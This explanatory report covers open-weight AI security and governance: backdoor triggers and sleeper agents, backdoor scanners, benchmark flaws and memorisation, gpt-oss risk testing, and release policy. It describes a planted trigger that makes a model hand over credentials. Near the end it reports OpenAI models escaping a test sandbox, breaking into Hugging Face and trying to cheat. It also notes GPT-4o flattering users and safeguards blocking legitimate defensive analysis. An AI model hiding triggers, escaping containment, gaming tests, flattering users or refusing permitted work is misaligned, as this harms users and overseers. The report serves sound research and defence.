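Testing has limits too. If a hidden trigger consists of three words in order from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. A tester can make informed guesses, but an attacker can choose a trigger that looks ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models known as sleeper agents to behave helpfully during evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour when, for example, the prompt gave a particular year.

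A backdoor in model weights would probably also lack the symptom that alerted Freund. The xz backdoor used extra processor time because it added work to each login, but an ordinary language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word whether or not a trigger has activated the backdoor.

### A trigger planted in Qwen

In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that ProjectDiscovery needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. ProjectDiscovery then ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool that lets a model work on a programmer's files. When the model encountered its trigger, it handed over the project's credentials (the passwords and keys that give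 access to other systems).

This demonstration, by people who sell security tools, shows that an attacker can create a hidden trigger cheaply, but not how many published models contain one. ProjectDiscovery warned that almost nothing organisations run today would detect such a trigger. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* likewise describes hidden triggers as nearly invisible to code review and to static analysis, which examines a program without running it.

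In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters, which would be about 1.4 million numbers in a seven-billion-parameter model. The result suggests that comparing the altered file with the original would reveal the changes but not their purpose.

### What a signature proves

In a joint paper, Microsoft and NVIDIA describe these risks and the controls that organisations must add when they host open-weight models themselves. They advise users to "establish provenance before behavior", which means finding out where a file came from before testing how it behaves. They argue that behavioural testing cannot establish what a file is. If a model arrives without a signature, they want the organisation to record its integrity as an open risk.

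To sign a model, its publisher computes a fingerprint, a short number derived from the whole file, and signs it with a secret key. The user computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. Changing one parameter produces a different fingerprint, so the check fails. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* (2025) announced signing for models in the company's catalogue.

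A valid signature proves that the key's holder signed the file, but not that the holder is honest, that nobody has stolen the key, or that the model is safe. The signatures on the bad xz packages were genuine, because Tan was entitled to sign them. If Alibaba signed Qwen, users could detect an altered copy passed off as the original. But if the attacker openly published the copy as an improved version, under a new name and a new key, its signature would be valid.

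Signatures also don't verify what happened before the publisher signed. The equivalent of a reproducible build for a model would be training it again, which outsiders can rarely do without the developer's training data.

Users therefore need behavioural tests as well. *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners to assess and reduce model risks. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but they can still miss a backdoor if they don't include its trigger.

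### Looking inside the model

Publishing the weights does let outsiders study a model's internal activity while it processes text, which is part of interpretability research. On 4 February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research behind a scanner that uses this access. Models tend to memorise the examples that an attacker trained them on, so the scanner first gets a model to reproduce memorised text, then picks out suspicious fragments and feeds them back in. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention and make the output much less random, so the scanner ranks the fragments by these signs. It needs the model's files and can't examine a closed model from outside, as The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

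*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that this approach detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five. Suppose it is 5 per cent and someone scans 10,000 models, of which ten have backdoors. The scanner would catch about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 others. It may also miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker has designed to avoid detection.

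Other researchers have found clues without setting off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a model that repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a marker for deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment highest, although none of them triggered the behaviour. In another model the trigger was a pair of passages from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An investigator would still have to work out the exact trigger, but these clues would narrow the search.

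NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has noted that many developers give the public little or no access to the inner workings of their advanced models. These developers can examine their own models, but outsiders can't repeat the work. More than 70 companies defended open weights in a July 2026 letter, writing that such models let people find vulnerabilities and fix them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes the letter, whose signatories included Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Some signatories publish open models or sell the hardware to run them, so they have a commercial interest in the argument.

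Access to the weights also made the attack on Qwen possible. A stranger can't alter a closed model and offer the copy for download without first stealing the weights. Users of a closed model have to trust the company that runs it, but users who download an open one may also have to trust whoever last modified the file.

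## Inspect and public benchmarks: open tools for testing AI models

Anyone who can't predict a model's behavior from its weights has to test it, and the tests are software that can contain mistakes. Developers and governments use the results to judge, for instance, whether a model could help someone break into computer networks. A faulty test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Several of the best-known testers now use Inspect, an open-source program that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2024.

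### Why a government published its testing software

AISI is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, approved Inspect's release. Computing's *UK AI Safety Institute releases 'Inspect' toolset to evaluate AI models* described it as the first release of a state-backed AI safety testing platform. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wanted "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*. With a common tool, a researcher in one country can rerun a test from another country without rebuilding the software. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) adds that AISI hoped open code would build trust.

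Inspect has the MIT licence, so anyone may adapt it, including the companies whose models it tests. The official repository belongs to a UK government account on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*. Outsiders can propose changes, but the account's owner controls who may merge them. By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, runs its evaluations on a platform it built with Inspect. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, replaced its in-house software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Other governments also use Inspect.

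A companion library, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and its rules for outside contributors have become stricter. Volunteers used to submit code for new evaluations, but the maintainers found they couldn't keep up quality and compatibility as the collection grew. Since 8 May 2026, authors have had to keep a new evaluation in their own repository and ask Inspect Evals to list it, as Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains. By November, the non-profit Generality Labs, which maintains the library, was accepting code only from pre-approved contributors, according to UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Others can still report faults and upload records of the runs that exposed them.

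### What happens when an evaluation runs

A small example in the introduction to UK AISI's *Inspect* starts with a dataset in which each row pairs a question with a target answer. In one row, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it; the target is "pantry". A solver, the series of steps that produces an answer, prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its reply and then prompts it to criticise that reply. A scorer compares the final answer with the target. The scorer here is also a language model, so it can make mistakes. Inspect records everything in a log.

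Safety tests often give the model tools. In a hacking test, the model might type commands on an isolated computer for dozens of turns while it looks for a hidden piece of text. Evaluators call the software that manages the turns and tools a scaffold.

To reproduce a published result, an outsider needs the same tasks, scaffold, scorer, model and model settings. The original log also helps, because it shows where the two runs diverged. Published results often omit some of this. SWE-bench Verified is a programming test with 500 tasks, but Epoch AI uses only 484 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. If a model solves 358 of 477 tasks, it scores 75 per cent, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.6 to 76.2 per cent, depending on how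 it did on the other 23.

The maintainers of Inspect Evals had a similar problem with settings. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* how they ran leading models on each new evaluation and checked that the scores came within 5 per cent of the original authors' results. Larger differences were fairly common because authors had not published details such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

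To save money, contributors often checked only 10 to 20 per cent of the questions. A sample of that size can easily mislead. If the true score is 50 per cent and a contributor tries 100 questions from a large benchmark, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or five percentage points. A perfectly correct copy would then miss the reference score by more than five points about a third of the time, and a faulty one could match it by luck.

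An outsider can keep an exact copy of an open-weight model and test it again years later. But a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

### A correction to CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. A team at Princeton University runs a public leaderboard for it. In late 2025 the team reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42 per cent with the team's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it scored 78 per cent. He also found errors in the grading.

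Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's developers, announced the corrections on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a range calculated from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the scorer rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions were vague enough to have several valid answers. The team checked eight of the model's rejected answers by hand and accepted them, and it removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online. The model's score rose from 78 to 95 per cent.

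Carlini works for Anthropic, so he had an interest in a higher score, but the Princeton team spent three days checking his findings before accepting them. Only the Opus 4.5 entry on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, has a hand-checked score. Other models may have lost points to the same errors, which would make Opus's lead over them look larger than it should.

Nobody had noticed these errors in CORE-Bench when the best systems scored about 20 per cent, because weak systems rarely produced a correct answer for the scorer to reject. The team concluded that automated grading was good enough for roughly the first 80 per cent of the benchmark and that people had to check the rest. That is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which requires fully automated scoring. Automation makes a test easy to repeat. The standard also calls for evidence that a model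 or a person can complete at least one sample, but one success would not have revealed the errors in CORE-Bench's other tasks.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug that developers fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code as it was before the repair, and must write its own fix. It passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. The benchmark also had a safety purpose, as *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the ability to complete such tasks to the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

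In February 2026 the company advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
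|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, shows the first kind. The tests require a function named get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail the tests.

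OpenAI chose problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the 500. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 per cent, only 2.7 points above the 80.9 per cent the best model had reached.

Some models passed problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, or 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. By comparison, the best published score had risen by only six points in the previous six months. In one of the 31 problems, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of Django, the web software the problem involved.

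To test more widely for memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could recall at least some of the original fixes or details of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given little more than the problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI also says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen before, but the audit doesn't establish how much memorization raised each model's score.

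Benchmark scores can be too low because of faulty tests or too high because models have memorised the answers, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out. For a company deciding whether a model is too capable to release, a score that is too low is the greater risk.

### Why the same tasks leak and get corrected

Anyone can open the pylint problem and confirm that the tests require a name the description leaves out. Developers can also collect the problem and its solution when they gather training data from the web. Withdrawing SWE-bench Verified would not undo this, because the original fixes were in public repositories before the benchmark existed. Publishing a corrected task or an explanation of the flaw adds material that a later model may learn.

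Public access doesn't provide the people to do a review either, as the xz project found. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark took at least 828 separate reviews, with six engineers on each of 138 problems, and OpenAI did it about 18 months after releasing the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent within eight months. By then, the company had started looking for faulty tasks there too. The rise could reflect better programming by the models, leaked answers or both.

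Some precautions take little effort. Benchmark creators can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks a file to be left out of training data, though this only works if AI developers look for it. The Princeton team encrypts the records of its test runs and publishes the script that decrypts them, so researchers can read them but automated web crawlers probably won't.

### Private tasks, public methods

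METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the full calculation, but only about 15 per cent of the roughly 230 tasks used are public. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours and 11 minutes on the private ones alone, a drop of 40 per cent. For most other models, the difference was 5 to 10 per cent.

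Such a gap could mean that Anthropic had trained the model on the public tasks, but the company told METR it had not. METR traced almost all of the gap to a few public AI research tasks in which the model has to make a program run faster or perform better. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at this kind of work in other tests, so METR thinks the scores are genuine. The comparison would be more conclusive if the public and private tasks were of the same kind.

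CORE-Bench also has a private set, drawn from public papers that the team doesn't name. A model may have been trained on some of these papers, but its developer can't easily prepare it for the particular questions in the set.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. If the pylint problem had been in a private set, competent models would have kept failing it, and no outsider could have pointed out why. Abbas and colleagues also note that outsiders have no standard way to get access to private sets. Private tasks don't stay entirely private in use, either. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally sends the tasks to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

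Private tasks are still useful for decisions about dangerous capabilities, provided someone other than their author can check them. An evaluator could publish the scorer and some sample tasks, let an independent reviewer see the rest in confidence, and release tasks once it stops using them. The public would have to trust the reviewer until the tasks are released.

### Who answers for a score

Inspect's maintainers supply it without a warranty, and the volunteers and small organisations behind many evaluations have little money for checking them. In September 2025 Arcadia Impact, which then ran Inspect Evals, sought enough funding for three full-time staff. AISI's contract covered the equivalent of 1.2, according to the group's funding appeal, *Inspect Evals*, which raised a further $50,000. Users at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had told the group about faults that the results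 didn't reveal, such as badly configured tools. A model that fails a hacking test because its command line doesn't work gets the same score as one that lacks the skill.

Both institutes have also used some of the same code. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a hacking test, on the one in Inspect Evals. If two governments get the same result from shared code, both may have made the same mistake.

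Under the library's new rules, updating a listing tells users that the person who updated it has "vouched for the eval at that particular commit", meaning one exact version of the code, according to Inspect Evals. This at least identifies who made the claim. But most quality checks only inform users and can't keep a poor evaluation off the list, and the person who vouches for an evaluation has no say in how others run it.

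The evaluator therefore has to answer for the result. It chooses the tasks, scaffold and settings, and it can read the logs to see whether a model failed for a trivial reason. It should also name the version of Inspect it used, since UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists ten releases between 3 and 26 September 2026. METR accepted this kind of responsibility in March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its calculations and published an explanation. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent.

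A developer that cites a score to justify releasing a model has to answer for that decision, even if somebody else ran the test. It can ask for the logs, pay for a second evaluation or delay the release, and Inspect's volunteers can't do any of this for it. The developer should also revise its safety report when an evaluator corrects a score, because a correction in a public repository doesn't change the published report.

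## Open-weight language models after release

A developer can't correct the copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded, so it has to look for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI had to do this for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released on 5 August 2025, which were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

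Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded in a Reddit discussion quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. Altman planned to publish an open-weight model in June 2025, then put it off because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. In July he delayed it again for safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

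Developers of open models had usually tested them as released, by measuring how often they refused harmful requests. Such tests show little about what a model can do after someone retrains it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead retrained a model as an attacker might. The team made a copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, that no longer refused requests, and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology training used specialist tasks and a web browser, and the hacking training used competition puzzles. The team assumed an attacker who had technical experts, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

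OpenAI tested whether the retrained gpt-oss would reach the level that the company's safety rules call "High". In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had placed below High. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four further tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was weaker than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or hacking.

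The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable at biology, though often by little. On the SecureBio tests, it averaged 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek; the other two models came out too late to be tested. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. They had retrained only gpt-oss, so they were comparing its most dangerous version with the other models as published. This probably made gpt-oss's contribution look larger than it was.

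As a precaution, OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model that had the full amount. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have had more success with filtering. Removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to leave a gap that an attacker can't easily fill, whereas halving the material may leave enough for the model to learn from.

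### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited outside reviewers to criticise the method before running the final experiments. One of them, METR, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's published table adds up to eight (METR, 2025). METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores, but not whether those scores should have stopped the release.

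The reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage about an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should release the weights. The threat model also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result for others to build on.

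The study measured how capable OpenAI's best methods could make the model in 2025. Someone who kept a copy can apply better methods in 2027, when the developer will no longer be able to withdraw the model.

OpenAI's comparison with existing open models can also miss a cumulative rise in dangerous abilities if every developer relies on it. Suppose ten successive releases each score 3 per cent higher than the last on some measure of dangerous ability. The tenth would score 34 per cent above the starting point (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34), yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

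### After the download

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. That figure may include repeated and automated downloads, so it isn't a count of users. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of modified gpt-oss versions, but Casper and colleagues report thousands of versions of open-weight text models made specifically to disable safeguards. Anyone with modest technical skill can remove a model's built-in refusals cheaply, and once one person publishes the altered model, others can download it. Companies can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for ordinary work.

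In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI quickly restored the previous version on its servers, and users got it without having to do anything. A corrected version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, would have reached only the users who chose to install it. A business that had built its own version on the faulty one would have had to repeat that work.

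The developer also stops seeing how people use the model. On its own servers, it can look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and keep records for investigators. It can also run separate filters on questions and answers, but users of a downloaded model can switch these off. They can usually also remove labels that mark text or images as machine-made.

Central control also has drawbacks for users. On 12 June 2026, the White House directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended them for all users. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of customers, including cybersecurity firms. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Nobody could have cut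 off a company running gpt-oss on its own machines like this. A hospital might see that as a reason to choose an open model, but it would be a serious problem for a regulator trying to stop a dangerous one.

### Hubs, hosts and deployers

Other organisations still have some control after the developer has lost it. They include deployers, model hubs such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, and cloud hosts, which run a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet.

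| | What it can still do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish a correction, warn users, take down the official copy | Copies that others hold |
| Model hub | Remove or hide a model, make users identify themselves or accept terms before downloading | Files already downloaded, or uploaded to another hub |
| Cloud host | Monitor use, close accounts, replace the version it runs | Other hosts and private machines |
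| Deployer | Add filters, limit what the model can do, keep logs, switch models | Anyone else's deployment |

A model hub can remove models without going to court because it sets the terms for using its site, but it has to find them first. A modified version may have a new name and no reference to the original. Tse and colleagues also warn that uploaders don't reliably carry over the original's use restrictions. A hub that removed every model that never refuses requests would also remove some that security researchers use.

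An open-weight model run by a cloud host can be almost as controllable as a closed one, because the host can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once. This matters more for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Attackers without a data centre would probably have to rent one, and the rental firm could ask who they were. However, well-funded groups have other options, and smaller models already run on laptops.

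Deployers have the most detailed control over an open model. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, points out that two developers could use the same open model for a nurses' advice line and a telephone scam. The software around the model determines what it can see, remember and do. The nurses' employer has good reasons to restrict that software and keep records. The scammers have none, so safeguards that depend on the deployer protect people mainly from careless rather than malicious deployers.

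### Licences that restrict use

Some developers try to control later use through the licence. They attach an acceptable use policy, a list of banned uses such as making weapons or harassing people. If the policy is part of the licence, a user who breaks it loses permission to use the model, and the developer can sue. BLOOM's licence works like this and also requires anyone who redistributes the model to impose the same restrictions on recipients.

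Most popular models have no acceptable use policy. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model, and 85 per cent stated a licence. The card or licence mentioned an acceptable use policy for only 106 models (21.2 per cent), while 61.4 per cent of the models used permissive open-source licences. One of these licences is Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss. It grants such broad rights that Chae and colleagues see no legal room in it for restrictions on use.

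Alibaba's Qwen models show how the two approaches can conflict. The models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, mostly under Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but neither the licence nor the model cards mention it. A user could reasonably say that she had accepted the licence and never seen the policy. American courts have often refused to enforce terms behind a link that users had no clear reason to notice.

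Even a well-drafted licence restriction may be hard to enforce. The developer might sue for copyright infringement, if copyright covers weights, or for breach of contract, if it can show that the user agreed to the terms. It must also find out about the misuse, and it can't monitor private machines. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people had used Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Someone injured by the misuse of a model is not a party to the licence, so they would usually have to rely on tort law or a statute.

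Developers seem to be moving away from these restrictions. *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, by aicentral, reports that Google used to publish its Gemma models with a list of prohibited uses but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Of the model families the article covers, only Llama still has its own restrictive licence. Permissive terms are simpler for businesses, and a developer gives up little by dropping restrictions it couldn't enforce. Still, a written prohibition can give a hub grounds to remove a model and show honest users which uses the developer doesn't allow.

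### The July 2026 letter

Kimi K3's performance set off a political dispute in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes K3 as approaching the level of the leading American models. Moonshot, K3's developer, says the model still trails the best closed models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. In June, before K3 appeared, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between the best open and closed models at about four months, according to aicentral. The estimate comes from an index that combines many tests, so the gap may be wider or narrower in a particular field such as biology. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

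Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. The companies' letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed on 24 July. It had 25 signatories that day, according to Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026). The reported total rose to 77 a few days later (PPC Land), 235 on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026) and more than 270 on 3 August (Microsoft, which hosts the letter, 2026). Some accounts give these later totals for 24 July. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they mostly sell access to closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

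The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers can't control weights once they are released, and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders can't detect, and that depending on a few providers creates single points of failure. They also argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models that they can run and adapt themselves. The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing power and to pay for shared data and testing tools.

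In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against companies that train their models on large amounts of a rival's output.

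Amodei disagrees with the signatories about who gains most from wide access. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. More open models would not necessarily speed up the vaccine. The signatories mostly discuss cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes fix a fault within hours of finding it. Both could be right about their own examples, which is a good reason to test each field separately.

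Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, as do the signatories that sell hardware or open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Anthropic earns money from models that only it can supply, as does OpenAI, which still signed.

On 31 July, Krikorian, whose organisation signed the letter, raised a different objection to Amodei's position. He wrote that a company revokes access through its contract with a customer, so it can cut off only its own customers, and the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". Most of the companies that publish the strongest open models are also outside the reach of American law. Krikorian is right that Anthropic can't switch off Kimi K3, and that no government can recall the two million models on Hugging Face.

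Some of the people Amodei worries about may have been Anthropic's customers. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. It found them because Claude runs on a system that the company oversees. A banned user can then turn to an open model. He loses a good deal by switching if the best open model is two years behind, but much less if it is four months behind, and in that case he could also wait for open models to catch up. Banning and reporting accounts therefore protects the public less as the gap narrows, though it can still interrupt a plan and give investigators a name.

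### When closed models refused to help

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and tried to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with advanced closed models. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the analysis as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models on its own machines.

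This is good evidence for the letter's claim that defenders need models they can run themselves. To understand an attack, an investigator has to examine malicious commands, and a cautious model may not be able to distinguish her from the attacker. She also can't wait several days for a company to review her account. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the incident an argument against restricting advanced AI to a few companies, and notes that open weights played no part in the attack. OpenAI's own models broke in while the company was testing them.

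The case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers. A model that will explain an intruder's code to Hugging Face will also explain it to another intruder. It isn't clear from the public accounts how much time the open models saved, or whether the staff could have managed without them. Hugging Face also has unusual advantages, including its own engineers and easy access to open models. It earns its money from open models and was one of the first 25 signatories, but its account of being blocked is still plausible.

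A closed provider could meet some of this need by approving trusted investigators and giving them a less restricted model. Hugging Face would have had help without anyone publishing the weights. But the arrangement has to exist before the attack, and the provider decides who qualifies. A small hospital might never apply. The June suspension of Anthropic's models also shows that defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A sensible security team would keep a tested open model ready even if it preferred a closed one for daily work.

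### Three proposals for future releases

Amodei's tests would apply before release, and he admits they would have to be global to work. Other proposals try to give developers options between keeping a model closed and publishing it without conditions, or to control what happens after release.

#### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels proposed in July 2025 that developers open a model in stages according to evidence of its safety. Approved researchers might get access first, then a wider group, and the public would get the weights only if tests showed that the risks were manageable. Independent institutes would set the standards and assess the models, and governments would enforce the standards.

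Tiered release would place the main burden on developers, but only in countries that made it compulsory. According to the paper, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A single developer outside the scheme could therefore undo much of its effect. The scheme also makes nobody responsible for dealing with a model that passes the tests but later turns out to be dangerous.

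#### Documents that travel with the model

Chae and colleagues want every open-weight model to carry three linked documents. A safety card would record which other models influenced it, how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and how it failed in realistic tests. A standard use policy would set out the prohibited purposes. A new licence, adapted from Apache 2.0, would make the policy legally binding. Hubs could require users to read the safety information before downloading, and could remove models that people repeatedly misused.

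If developers adopted the documents, the licence would bind people who accepted it and might bind those who modified or redistributed the model. A careful company could see that a model descended from gpt-oss and check whether the original tests still applied. But someone who wanted to hide a model's history could delete the card and upload the file under another name. The proposal suggests cryptographic signatures and automatic tracking to help with this. Signatures would not reveal a fault hidden in the weights, and the proposal does not make hubs responsible for checking for one. It also leaves liability law aside, so it does not assign anyone the duty to compensate people the model harms.

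#### The November framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published the most detailed of the three proposals. They come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open models. They divide models into three zones:

- A developer may publish a green-zone model in full, provided that the risk would still be broadly acceptable after someone had removed its safeguards or retrained it for harm.
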